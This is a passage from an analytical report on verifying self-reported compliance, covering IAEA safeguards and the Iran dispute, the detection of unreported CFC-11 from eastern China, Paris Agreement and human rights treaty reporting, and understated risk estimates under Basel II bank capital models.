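Detection is harder than that ratio suggests. If errors in the yearly balance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, an agency that accepts a false alarm in one honest year out of twenty must set the alarm at about 132 kilograms. Removing 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. A state would have to remove about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 95 percent.

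Monthly balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant separates about 667 kilograms a month, so a 1 percent error is 6.7 kilograms, and a monthly balance would detect the loss of 8 kilograms in one month about a third of the time. But twelve tests a year at the same alarm level would create a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm at a plant where nothing had been diverted. A slow diversion is still hard to detect, because an instrument that reads slightly high or low every month produces the same pattern. These calculations leave out errors in measuring the material still inside the plant, which make detection harder.

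In 2003 the Japanese government acknowledged that measured plutonium at its Tokai plant fell about 206 kilograms short of the amount expected over 25 years of operation. It later attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained, and reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms. Nobody showed that Japan had diverted any plutonium. Accounting alone cannot establish whether any has been diverted from a plant of this kind, so the agency also depends on cameras, process monitoring and inspectors who stay on site.

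### Iraq and North Korea

The checks described so far test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material exists in the stated form and amount. A declaration must also be complete, meaning that it includes everything the state should have declared. Two cases in the early 1990s showed how different these tests are.

Iraq accepted NPT safeguards in 1972. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country. Inspectors then discovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, partly by an electromagnetic method that the United States had used during the Second World War. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq's safeguards obligation had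 always covered all of its nuclear material, but checking declared material gave inspectors little chance of finding what Iraq left out.

Iraq had also planned to divert material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build a single bomb using highly enriched uranium extracted from safeguarded fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and the agency learned of the plan only in 1995. Even if a state's accounts were correct at one inspection, it could still divert the material before the next.

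Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declaration almost immediately. In May 1992 the country reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. It let inspectors take samples at its Yongbyon site, and probably underestimated how much these would reveal. Plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, and about 5 percent of this decays into americium-241 each year. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste that supposedly came from the same operation.

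This was strong independent evidence because North Korea could not alter the rate of radioactive decay as it could its own accounts. The agency could not tell from the samples how much plutonium North Korea had made, so it wanted to examine two sites that appeared in US satellite images to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 it requested a special inspection, which under the model agreement can go beyond the strategic points when routine information is inadequate. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

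### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to help inspectors check whether states' declarations are complete. A state that adopts it must declare its uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research, manufacture of items such as centrifuge components, and every building on a nuclear site, in addition to its nuclear material. An undeclared enrichment plant needs equipment and trained people as well as uranium, so the wider declarations give the agency more places to notice an inconsistency.

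Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to locations outside the strategic points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles may show that someone enriched uranium there. The state can protect commercial secrets, for example by covering equipment, provided inspectors can answer the question they came to resolve.

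More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, though the NPT does not require them to. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the provisions voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021. During the second period, inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had not declared, so the protocol helped produce the evidence in the present dispute.

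### Powers that states kept

A state can refuse individual inspectors. The agency must then propose someone else, and its main remedy for repeated refusals is to take the matter to its board. Refusals can exclude the inspectors best able to spot a problem. Asharq Al-Awsat's 2024 news report *Grossi* lists Iran's exclusion of uranium-enrichment experts among the disputes between Iran and the agency.

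The 35 governments on the board, not the inspectors, decide whether a state has broken its agreement. These governments have allies, trade interests and nuclear industries of their own. Leaving the decision to them spares the inspectors from making a political judgement, but the board may not act on clear technical findings until a majority agrees.

A state can also stop cooperating. An agreement under the NPT remains binding while the state belongs to the treaty, but the agency cannot force its way into a building. The treaty allows a party to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its final withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

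### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

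The dispute over new plants is also about when states must report them. States once had to submit a facility's design before nuclear material arrived, normally at least 180 days ahead. The current rule requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021, in effect changing its own deadline. The IAEA could only object, and in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, it insists that Iran had no right to stop applying the rule and notes that no other comparable state has done the same.

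The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. New US and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. By early June Iran had let inspectors back into the Bushehr power plant, but it had not let them into any of its other declared facilities during that reporting period.

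The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium before the first attacks. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235, of which the agency had verified 432.9. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90 percent, so Iran would normally need to enrich the stock further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check.

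Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Commercial satellite images have become a partial substitute for inspections. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge about the material, and even if inspectors returned, they would need a fresh count to restore it.

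Physical danger can explain only part of Iran's refusal to allow inspections. Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That may be true of a collapsed tunnel, but the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. It also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office in Tehran, so no one would have had to enter a damaged building.

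Iran's stronger argument is that its enemies might use what inspectors learn against it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this might tempt inspectors to spy. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a state now has less incentive to declare honestly if an attacker could use the declaration to choose targets. Yet the same secrecy would protect a weapons programme, and the agency cannot tell from outside whether a state fears attack or is hiding weapons work.

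The board took more than a year to act on its finding. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but it postponed doing so three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article. On 9 September 2026, the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the council. A similar referral in 2006 led to sanctions.

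In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The finding reflects missing evidence and does not establish that Iran is building a weapon. Director General Rafael Grossi proposed gradual steps towards the return of inspectors. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes. Grossi had told the board in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but Iran wanted a condemnation of these strikes in particular.

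## Ozone and climate treaties: national reports and measurements of the air

The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium because its inspectors could not enter the sites that held it. Gases that escape into the air are easier to track because they drift across borders, where scientists can measure them without the emitting country's permission. In 2018, air samples showed that someone was probably making a banned chemical that no government had reported making.

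### Reporting and non-compliance under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developed countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with minor exceptions.

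Governments write the rules together. If they cannot agree on a faster phase-out for a chemical the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can impose one. A government cannot exempt itself by objecting, which whaling states could do. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Each government reports every year how much of each chemical its companies produced, imported and exported. Consumption is then a matter of arithmetic:

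consumption = production + imports − exports.

A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as having consumed 70 tonnes. Countries have nine months after the end of each year to file their data, according to the treaty text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office within the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Many governments used to miss the deadline. According to UNEP, only 88 of the 168 parties that owed data for 1997 had sent it by the end of October 1998.

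National reports depend on what companies tell their governments. Officials can compare one country's exports with another's imports, but a chemical that a factory makes illegally and sells at home appears in neither set of figures.

The Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, looks into suspected breaches. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the procedure. A government with doubts about another's compliance writes to the secretariat with supporting information, and the secretariat has two weeks to send a copy to the other government. The secretariat can also raise a case itself, and a government can report its own difficulties. The committee makes recommendations to the full meeting of parties, which decides what to do. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, including trading rights and access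 to the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of compliance.

With this mixture of help and pressure, a country loses less by admitting a problem, which is the condition Kaplow and Shavell identified for honest self-reporting. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and tied international aid to its progress. Russia protested, but it ended CFC production in 2000 after foreign donors paid to close the plants.

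The fund's leverage depends on its willingness to withhold money. In a briefing to the fund's executive committee, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2026), a campaign group, noted that 12 countries had applied for funding without having submitted their 2025 data. The briefing also lists five countries whose own reports showed too much consumption of HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced many CFCs. Four of the five already had agreed plans for a complete phase-out.

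### How air samples revealed unreported CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to form the bubbles in insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still held a large amount of the gas and continued to leak it, but these emissions should have declined as the remaining amount shrank.

Scientists estimate global emissions from the amount of gas in the air and how quickly that amount changes. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 slowly. If *B* is the total in the atmosphere and *T* is the gas's average lifetime there, then

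yearly emissions = *B*/*T* + yearly change in *B*.

From 2002 to 2012 the atmosphere held on average about 5,800 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 101 gigagrams should have disappeared each year. The total fell by only 0.85 percent, or 49 gigagrams, a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 52. By 2015–17 the total was about 5,400 gigagrams and fell by only 0.4 percent a year. The same calculation then gives emissions of about 72 gigagrams a year.

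Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, made this calculation in more detail. Most of them worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose remote stations collect air around the world. They estimated CFC-11 emissions at 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year in 2002–12 and 67 ± 3 in 2014–16, an increase of 13 ± 5, or about a quarter.

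A slower decline might also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11, or that winds were mixing it differently. Computer simulations using real weather data suggested that such changes could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which in the simulations happened only when emissions rose. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases after 2012. Researchers used wind patterns to trace that air to eastern Asia.

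Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. For old products, such as insulation in demolished buildings, to explain the extra gas, the share of their CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years. But measured emissions were falling in the United States, which had used a lot of the gas in the 1970s. Accidental production during the manufacture of other chemicals seemed too small to explain the rise.

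### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations measure the global total of a gas well because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but this mixing also makes it hard to tell where the gas came from. Stations closer to the source can detect individual plumes of pollution. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two such stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used wind data to work out which areas the air in each plume had crossed, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched all the readings.

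They found that eastern China emitted 7 ± 3 gigagrams more per year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

Investigators had reached Chinese factories a year earlier. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. EIA told the parties to the treaty that it had surveyed 21 companies in total. According to EIA, producers and traders said that most of the industry preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reports that one company said local officials warned it before inspections. Laboratories later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies that EIA had investigated.

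EIA calculated that use on this scale could explain most of the extra emissions. The calculation extrapolated the answers of 21 companies, a small sample, to a whole industry. But the factory interviews and the air measurements shared almost no sources of error, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

### China's inspections and the fall in emissions

In August 2018 China's environment ministry said it would send inspectors to foam companies and ask local authorities to organise "self-checks". Euronews (2018) reported that the ministry promised criminal prosecutions but admitted that illegal producers were hard to find because they hid their operations. At that year's meeting of the parties, China's delegate described two raids in which inspectors had seized 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* notes that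 a draft statement brought the Multilateral Fund into the response, which could have led to either financial penalties or more help. The parties asked for further scientific work and action against illegal production, but they did not formally find China in non-compliance.

*'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that ministry officials checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten, or under 1 percent, compared with 86 percent of the companies EIA surveyed. The authorities seized about 114 tonnes of the chemical between 2010 and the end of 2018, while eastern China's emissions had risen by some 7,000 tonnes a year.

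Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. EIA's companies were not a random sample, and inspectors can seize only what is in a warehouse on the day of a raid. The inspections also began after weeks of international publicity, so companies had time to switch to another blowing agent. Even so, the amounts seized were far too small to account for the rise.

The ministry's environmental cooperation centre also cited the foam industry's trade association, which had compared purchases of legal blowing agents with the amount of foam produced. The two matched, so the centre called significant use of CFC-11 "impossible". But the figures came from the industry under suspicion. A factory that recorded CFC-11 as a legal substitute would have produced the same match, much as invented fin whales made Soviet whaling accounts balance. More reasonably, the centre pointed out that the location and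 size of the emissions were uncertain, and it said that China planned its own monitoring stations.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined the NOAA measurements with those of a second international network and corrected for year-to-year changes in the winds. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) examined the regional data. A NOAA fact sheet (2021) brings the two sets of estimates together.

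| CFC-11 emissions, gigagrams a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of high emissions | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC-11 emissions were high in eastern China from 2014 to 2017 and worldwide until 2017 or 2018. The uncertainty ranges for the global estimates overlap, but much of the uncertainty is about how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. A different lifetime would move every year's estimate in the same direction and barely alter the difference between years. Scientists therefore know the changes in emissions more precisely than the levels. Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019.

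Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions there of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other a by-product of making it, rose and fell over the same period. This suggests that factories were making CFC-11, because old foam would not release the ingredient.

Montzka and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere. The decline came before the coronavirus pandemic, so the economic slowdown of 2020 can't explain it. Chinese authorities also reported arrests and the demolition of production sites, according to a release on the German science news service idw. Publicity may have persuaded producers to stop before inspectors found them, and no one can separate its effect from that of the raids. The air measurements gave China's government a reason to act and let everyone else check whether emissions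 had fallen.

### What the monitoring stations could not see

The two Asian stations could detect emissions from eastern China, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect their emissions. Because of these gaps, scientists have not identified the region or regions behind the remaining emissions, according to the NOAA fact sheet.

Stations also measure only the gas that escapes, while the treaty limits production. Most of the CFC-11 in a new foam panel stays there for years. Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production had added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the amount stored in products by the start of 2020. The range is wide because nobody knows how much gas leaked during manufacture. For the same reason, they could not show that illegal production had ended. Emissions in 2019 may have been 2 to 24 gigagrams higher than they would have been without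 the illegal production.

Detection also took years. Emissions rose after 2012, but the first paper reporting the rise appeared in May 2018, because scientists needed several years of data to distinguish it from natural variation. A brief period of illegal production might have ended before anyone could prove it.

Closing the gaps requires money and the consent of the countries that would host new stations. In 2026 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat told the parties that it was still looking for suitable sites and had begun informal talks with the governments concerned. Its published funding estimates include pilot projects for regional monitoring between 2027 and 2032. Existing stations also need continued funding. A Chinese foam maker could not alter NOAA's readings, but NOAA relies on the US budget, and in 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the laboratory that produces those readings.

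### Targets that each country writes for itself

The Montreal Protocol gives all countries in a group the same limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each government sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, and then reports on its progress. Each new target is supposed to go further than the last, but no international body can reject a weak one. AI developers similarly choose the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

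Governments submit biennial transparency reports, which contain an inventory of greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to follow progress toward the target. Developed countries must also report the money and technology they have provided to poorer ones. Developing countries that lack capacity can use simpler methods for some items, and they decide for themselves whether they need to.

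A team of experts nominated by governments then examines the report. The experts check whether it follows the agreed guidelines, put questions to the government and recommend improvements. They may not make political judgements or assess whether the target is adequate, whether the country's policies are adequate to meet it, or whether a developing country needed the simpler methods. So a government could set a target it would reach without doing anything, document it perfectly and receive a clean review.

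After the review, other governments can question the country in writing and at a public session. A separate compliance committee can act when a government fails to submit a target or a required report, but it cannot judge the target's content. The agreement describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". That design helped attract almost every country, including several that would have refused binding limits.

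The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. Only about a dozen governments had filed by the end of the UN climate conference that November, and fewer than half of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline. The total passed 100 during 2025. Some of the missing reports were not breaches, because the poorest countries and small island states may file when they choose. The second round is due by 31 December 2026. Many governments filed shortly before the first deadline, so counts taken before the second won't reliably show how many will comply.

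The United States filed a first report but has no duty to file a second, because its withdrawal from the agreement took effect in January 2026. It had already failed to submit its annual emissions inventory in April 2025, although officials had prepared one. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it.

### Checking inventories from space

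Most national inventories contain few direct measurements of emissions. Officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the average release per unit:

emissions = activity × emission factor.

If a country has 1,000 gas wells and uses an emission factor of 2 tonnes of methane per well per year, it reports 2,000 tonnes. If 20 of those wells each leak 200 tonnes a year, they alone release 4,000 tonnes. The report can be wrong even when officials count every well and follow the guidelines.

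Shen, Jacob and colleagues (2023), in *National quantifications of methane emissions from fuel exploitation*, compared the methane emissions that governments reported to the UN with satellite measurements from 2018 to 2020. They adjusted a map of expected emissions until a model of the atmosphere reproduced the methane the satellite had observed. Their estimate for the world's oil and gas industry was 62.7 ± 11.5 million tonnes a year, about 30 percent more than governments had reported. The reported total, around 48 million tonnes, was below the lower end of that estimate. Most of the gap came from the United States, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan.

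The comparison shows under-reporting but does not prove that it was deliberate, since some governments used poor emission factors and others had not updated their figures for years. It is also less reliable for countries where cloud, snow or darkness leaves few usable satellite readings, because the result there stays close to the map the researchers started with.

Carbon dioxide is harder still to check this way. CFC-11 has no natural sources and governments had reported almost no production, so a rise in emissions was suspicious in itself. Plants, soils and oceans absorb and release far more carbon dioxide than people emit, and most human emissions are legal. To contradict a country's inventory, a measurement would have to separate the emissions of its factories and cars from the carbon dioxide its forests absorb and release. The Paris Agreement's reviewers examine what the government has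 submitted and have no mandate to produce a rival estimate.

### Whether reporting without penalties changes conduct

Human rights treaties have the longest record of reporting with almost no sanctions. Under the Convention Against Torture, adopted in 1984, governments report every four years to a committee of ten independent experts. The committee questions officials in Geneva and publishes recommendations, but it cannot punish anyone. Sceptics doubt that this works. Oona Hathaway, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than those that had not.

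Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from their earlier studies, which compared how often each country had gone through the reporting process with indicators of its conduct over time. One study used a new dataset of reports to the torture committee, and another examined women's rights. Countries that had taken part more often went on to have less torture and other physical abuse, and less discrimination against women. The pattern concerned repeated participation, so a single report would not be expected to achieve much.

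One difficulty is selection, because governments choose whether to report, and those that do may already be planning to improve. Creamer and Simmons answer that reporting states were initially no better at respecting rights than the others, and that the association between reporting and improvement held under several statistical methods. This addresses the concern that only well-behaved countries report, but it does less to rule out differences that arise later. Suppose two countries begin with equally bad records and one then elects a government that wants to end torture. That government may both retrain the police and send its overdue reports to Geneva, so the data would link reporting with improvement even if the reports had no effect. Researchers can adjust for elections and other changes they can measure, but they have no data on a new minister's intentions.

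Studies may also err in the other direction and understate the benefit of reporting, because indicators of torture rely largely on published accounts of abuse. If the reporting process encourages journalists and campaigners to look harder, recorded abuse can rise while actual abuse falls.

The 2020 article suggests how reporting could improve governments' conduct. Officials who prepare a report have to collect data that their government may never have gathered, and they meet experts who expect better conduct. Local groups submit their own accounts, newspapers cover the hearings, and regional courts draw on the committees' views. Creamer and Simmons found that reports had become more thorough and candid over the years, and that local groups and media had become more involved. They say they did not test whether each of these causes better conduct. The evidence on candour also covers only governments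 that submit reports.

They point to a similar development among companies. A 2010 US law required firms to disclose whether armed groups in the Congo controlled the mines that supplied certain minerals. Most early reports were useless because companies said they could not tell. Some firms then began to trace their suppliers, and outside auditors learned to certify mines. But a regulator could punish violations of that law, while a UN committee can use only persuasion and publicity.

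On this account, review without sanctions works mainly through people inside the country who can use the findings against their own government. The Paris Agreement gives these people less help than human rights treaties do. Human rights committees accept rival reports from local groups and can question officials about them, whereas in the Paris sessions only governments can ask questions and campaign groups can only watch.

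## Bank capital: requirements computed with the banks' own models

Many large banks use their own estimates of loan risk to calculate how much capital they must hold, so a lower estimate saves them money at once. They have more at stake than governments that choose some of their own emission factors when reporting greenhouse gas emissions, because a low emissions total earns a government little directly.

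### Why banks hold capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that makes €100 of loans with €92 of borrowed money and €8 of capital can lose €8 and still repay its creditors. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue give creditors less reason to object, so regulators set a minimum.

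The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, set the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. It sorted assets into a few classes, gave each class a risk weight, and required capital of 8 percent of the weighted total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling airline. Since the airline paid more interest, the rule gave banks an incentive to pick the riskier borrowers in each class.

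The committee's second accord, Basel II (June 2004), kept fixed weights as the standard approach but let banks use an "internal ratings-based" approach if a supervisor approved their models. In this approach, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much the bank would lose. German supervisors required evidence that a bank had used a model internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

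### The formula and who designed it

Banks supply the estimates, but the committee wrote the formula that turns them into a capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets it out. For a loan to a large company, the capital required as a share of the amount owed is

*K* = *LGD* × (*D* − *PD*) × *A*, where

*D* = N[(G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)].

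- *PD*, the probability of default, is the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower defaults within a year in normal conditions.
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover.
- *R*, the correlation, measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. The formula sets it at 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × *PD*)), so it lies between 12 and 24 percent and is higher for safer borrowers.
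- N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a point on the bell curve into a probability, and G is its inverse.
- *D* is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The 0.999 in the formula sets this confidence level of 99.9 percent.
- *A* raises the requirement for longer loans. For a loan of *M* years it is (1 + (*M* − 2.5) × *b*) / (1 − 1.5 × *b*), where *b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln *PD*)².

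The formula subtracts *PD* because banks are supposed to use interest income and provisions to cover their average losses. Capital covers the additional losses of a bad year.

The industry influenced several parts of this design. The committee set the correlations for mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans partly by working backwards from large banks' own calculations of how much capital they needed. It also used supervisors' records of past losses, but any optimism in the banks' calculations could still have passed into the rule. The committee derived the maturity adjustment from a model similar to a commercial product, KMV Portfolio Manager. The correlations for company loans came from supervisors' data.

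The Basel Committee also wanted banks to adopt the new approach. The 2004 text allowed for a scaling factor that would keep total capital roughly constant while giving banks an incentive to use the more advanced methods.

### What a lower estimate is worth

Take a €10 million loan for 2.5 years, with a loss given default of 45 percent.

| | *PD* of 1% | *PD* of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, *R* | 19.3% | 21.3% |
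| Default rate in the bad year, *D* | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Maturity factor, *A* | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement, *K* | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Capital for the loan | €739,000 | €557,000 |

Halving the estimate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the bank's capital requirement by €182,000, or about a quarter. For a riskier borrower, cutting the estimate from 5 to 4 percent would lower it by only about €82,000.

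The committee chose a confidence level as high as 99.9 percent partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, but that margin shrinks quickly if the errors all understate risk. If a bank reported a default probability of 0.5 percent for a whole portfolio of borrowers when the true figure was 1 percent, losses would exceed its capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000, leaving aside the maturity adjustment.

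### German loans before and after the switch

German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages after 2007, because supervisors approved one model at a time. A bank could have some loans for which the capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that still had fixed risk weights. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirement.

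In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this difference to test whether the rule changed what banks reported. They studied loans of at least €1.5 million from 45 banks between 2008 and 2012, with about 238,000 yearly observations under the model-based approach and 59,000 under fixed weights. Banks predicted an average default rate of 2.6 percent for the fixed-weight loans, and 2.2 percent defaulted. Banks predicted 1.8 percent for the model-based loans, and 2.6 percent defaulted.

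The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. A bank whose capital requirement depended on the estimate reported a default probability 22 to 29 percent lower than a bank whose requirement did not. For a typical loan, correcting the gap would raise the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The understatement was proportionally largest where it saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported default probability and calculated the capital needed for €100 of unsecured lending.

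| Loans by reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of the prediction | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Riskiest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across the sample, using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion to the capital requirement for unsecured lending, an increase of 76 percent. The estimate is rough, and the period includes a recession, when defaults normally exceed forecasts. But the shortfall lasted through the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their fixed-weight loans in the same way. For loans under the model-based approach, banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same company.

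Banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates. Reported default probabilities barely changed when existing loans moved to the new approach, and a sudden fall would have attracted supervisors' attention. But by 2010 banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have ignored unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management.

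The "winner's curse" could also explain low risk estimates for new loans, without any intention to mislead. If several banks make honest mistakes about a borrower's risk, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan. Only that bank's estimate then enters the records.

The interest rates count against this explanation. Banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on model-based loans and 7.9 percent on the others, and the difference remained for loans to the same company. A bank that honestly thought a borrower was safer should have charged less. The evidence is not conclusive, because Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from repayment patterns and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations. They do not accuse banks of fraud, and their results are consistent with supervisors either missing the problem or being too close to the banks.

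Supervisors could have missed that banks were underestimating defaults because they assessed models separately. In the safest group, banks predicted that 0.06 percent of borrowers would default each year, but 0.53 percent did. A model covering 200 such borrowers would predict about one default every eight years. At the actual rate, there would be about one a year, but none in roughly a third of years.

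### Different banks, same borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

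The lowest-reporting bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and the highest-reporting bank's averaged 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. When the ratio of a bank's highest-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probability was 0.07 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the 0.7 percent median estimate for a typical loan.

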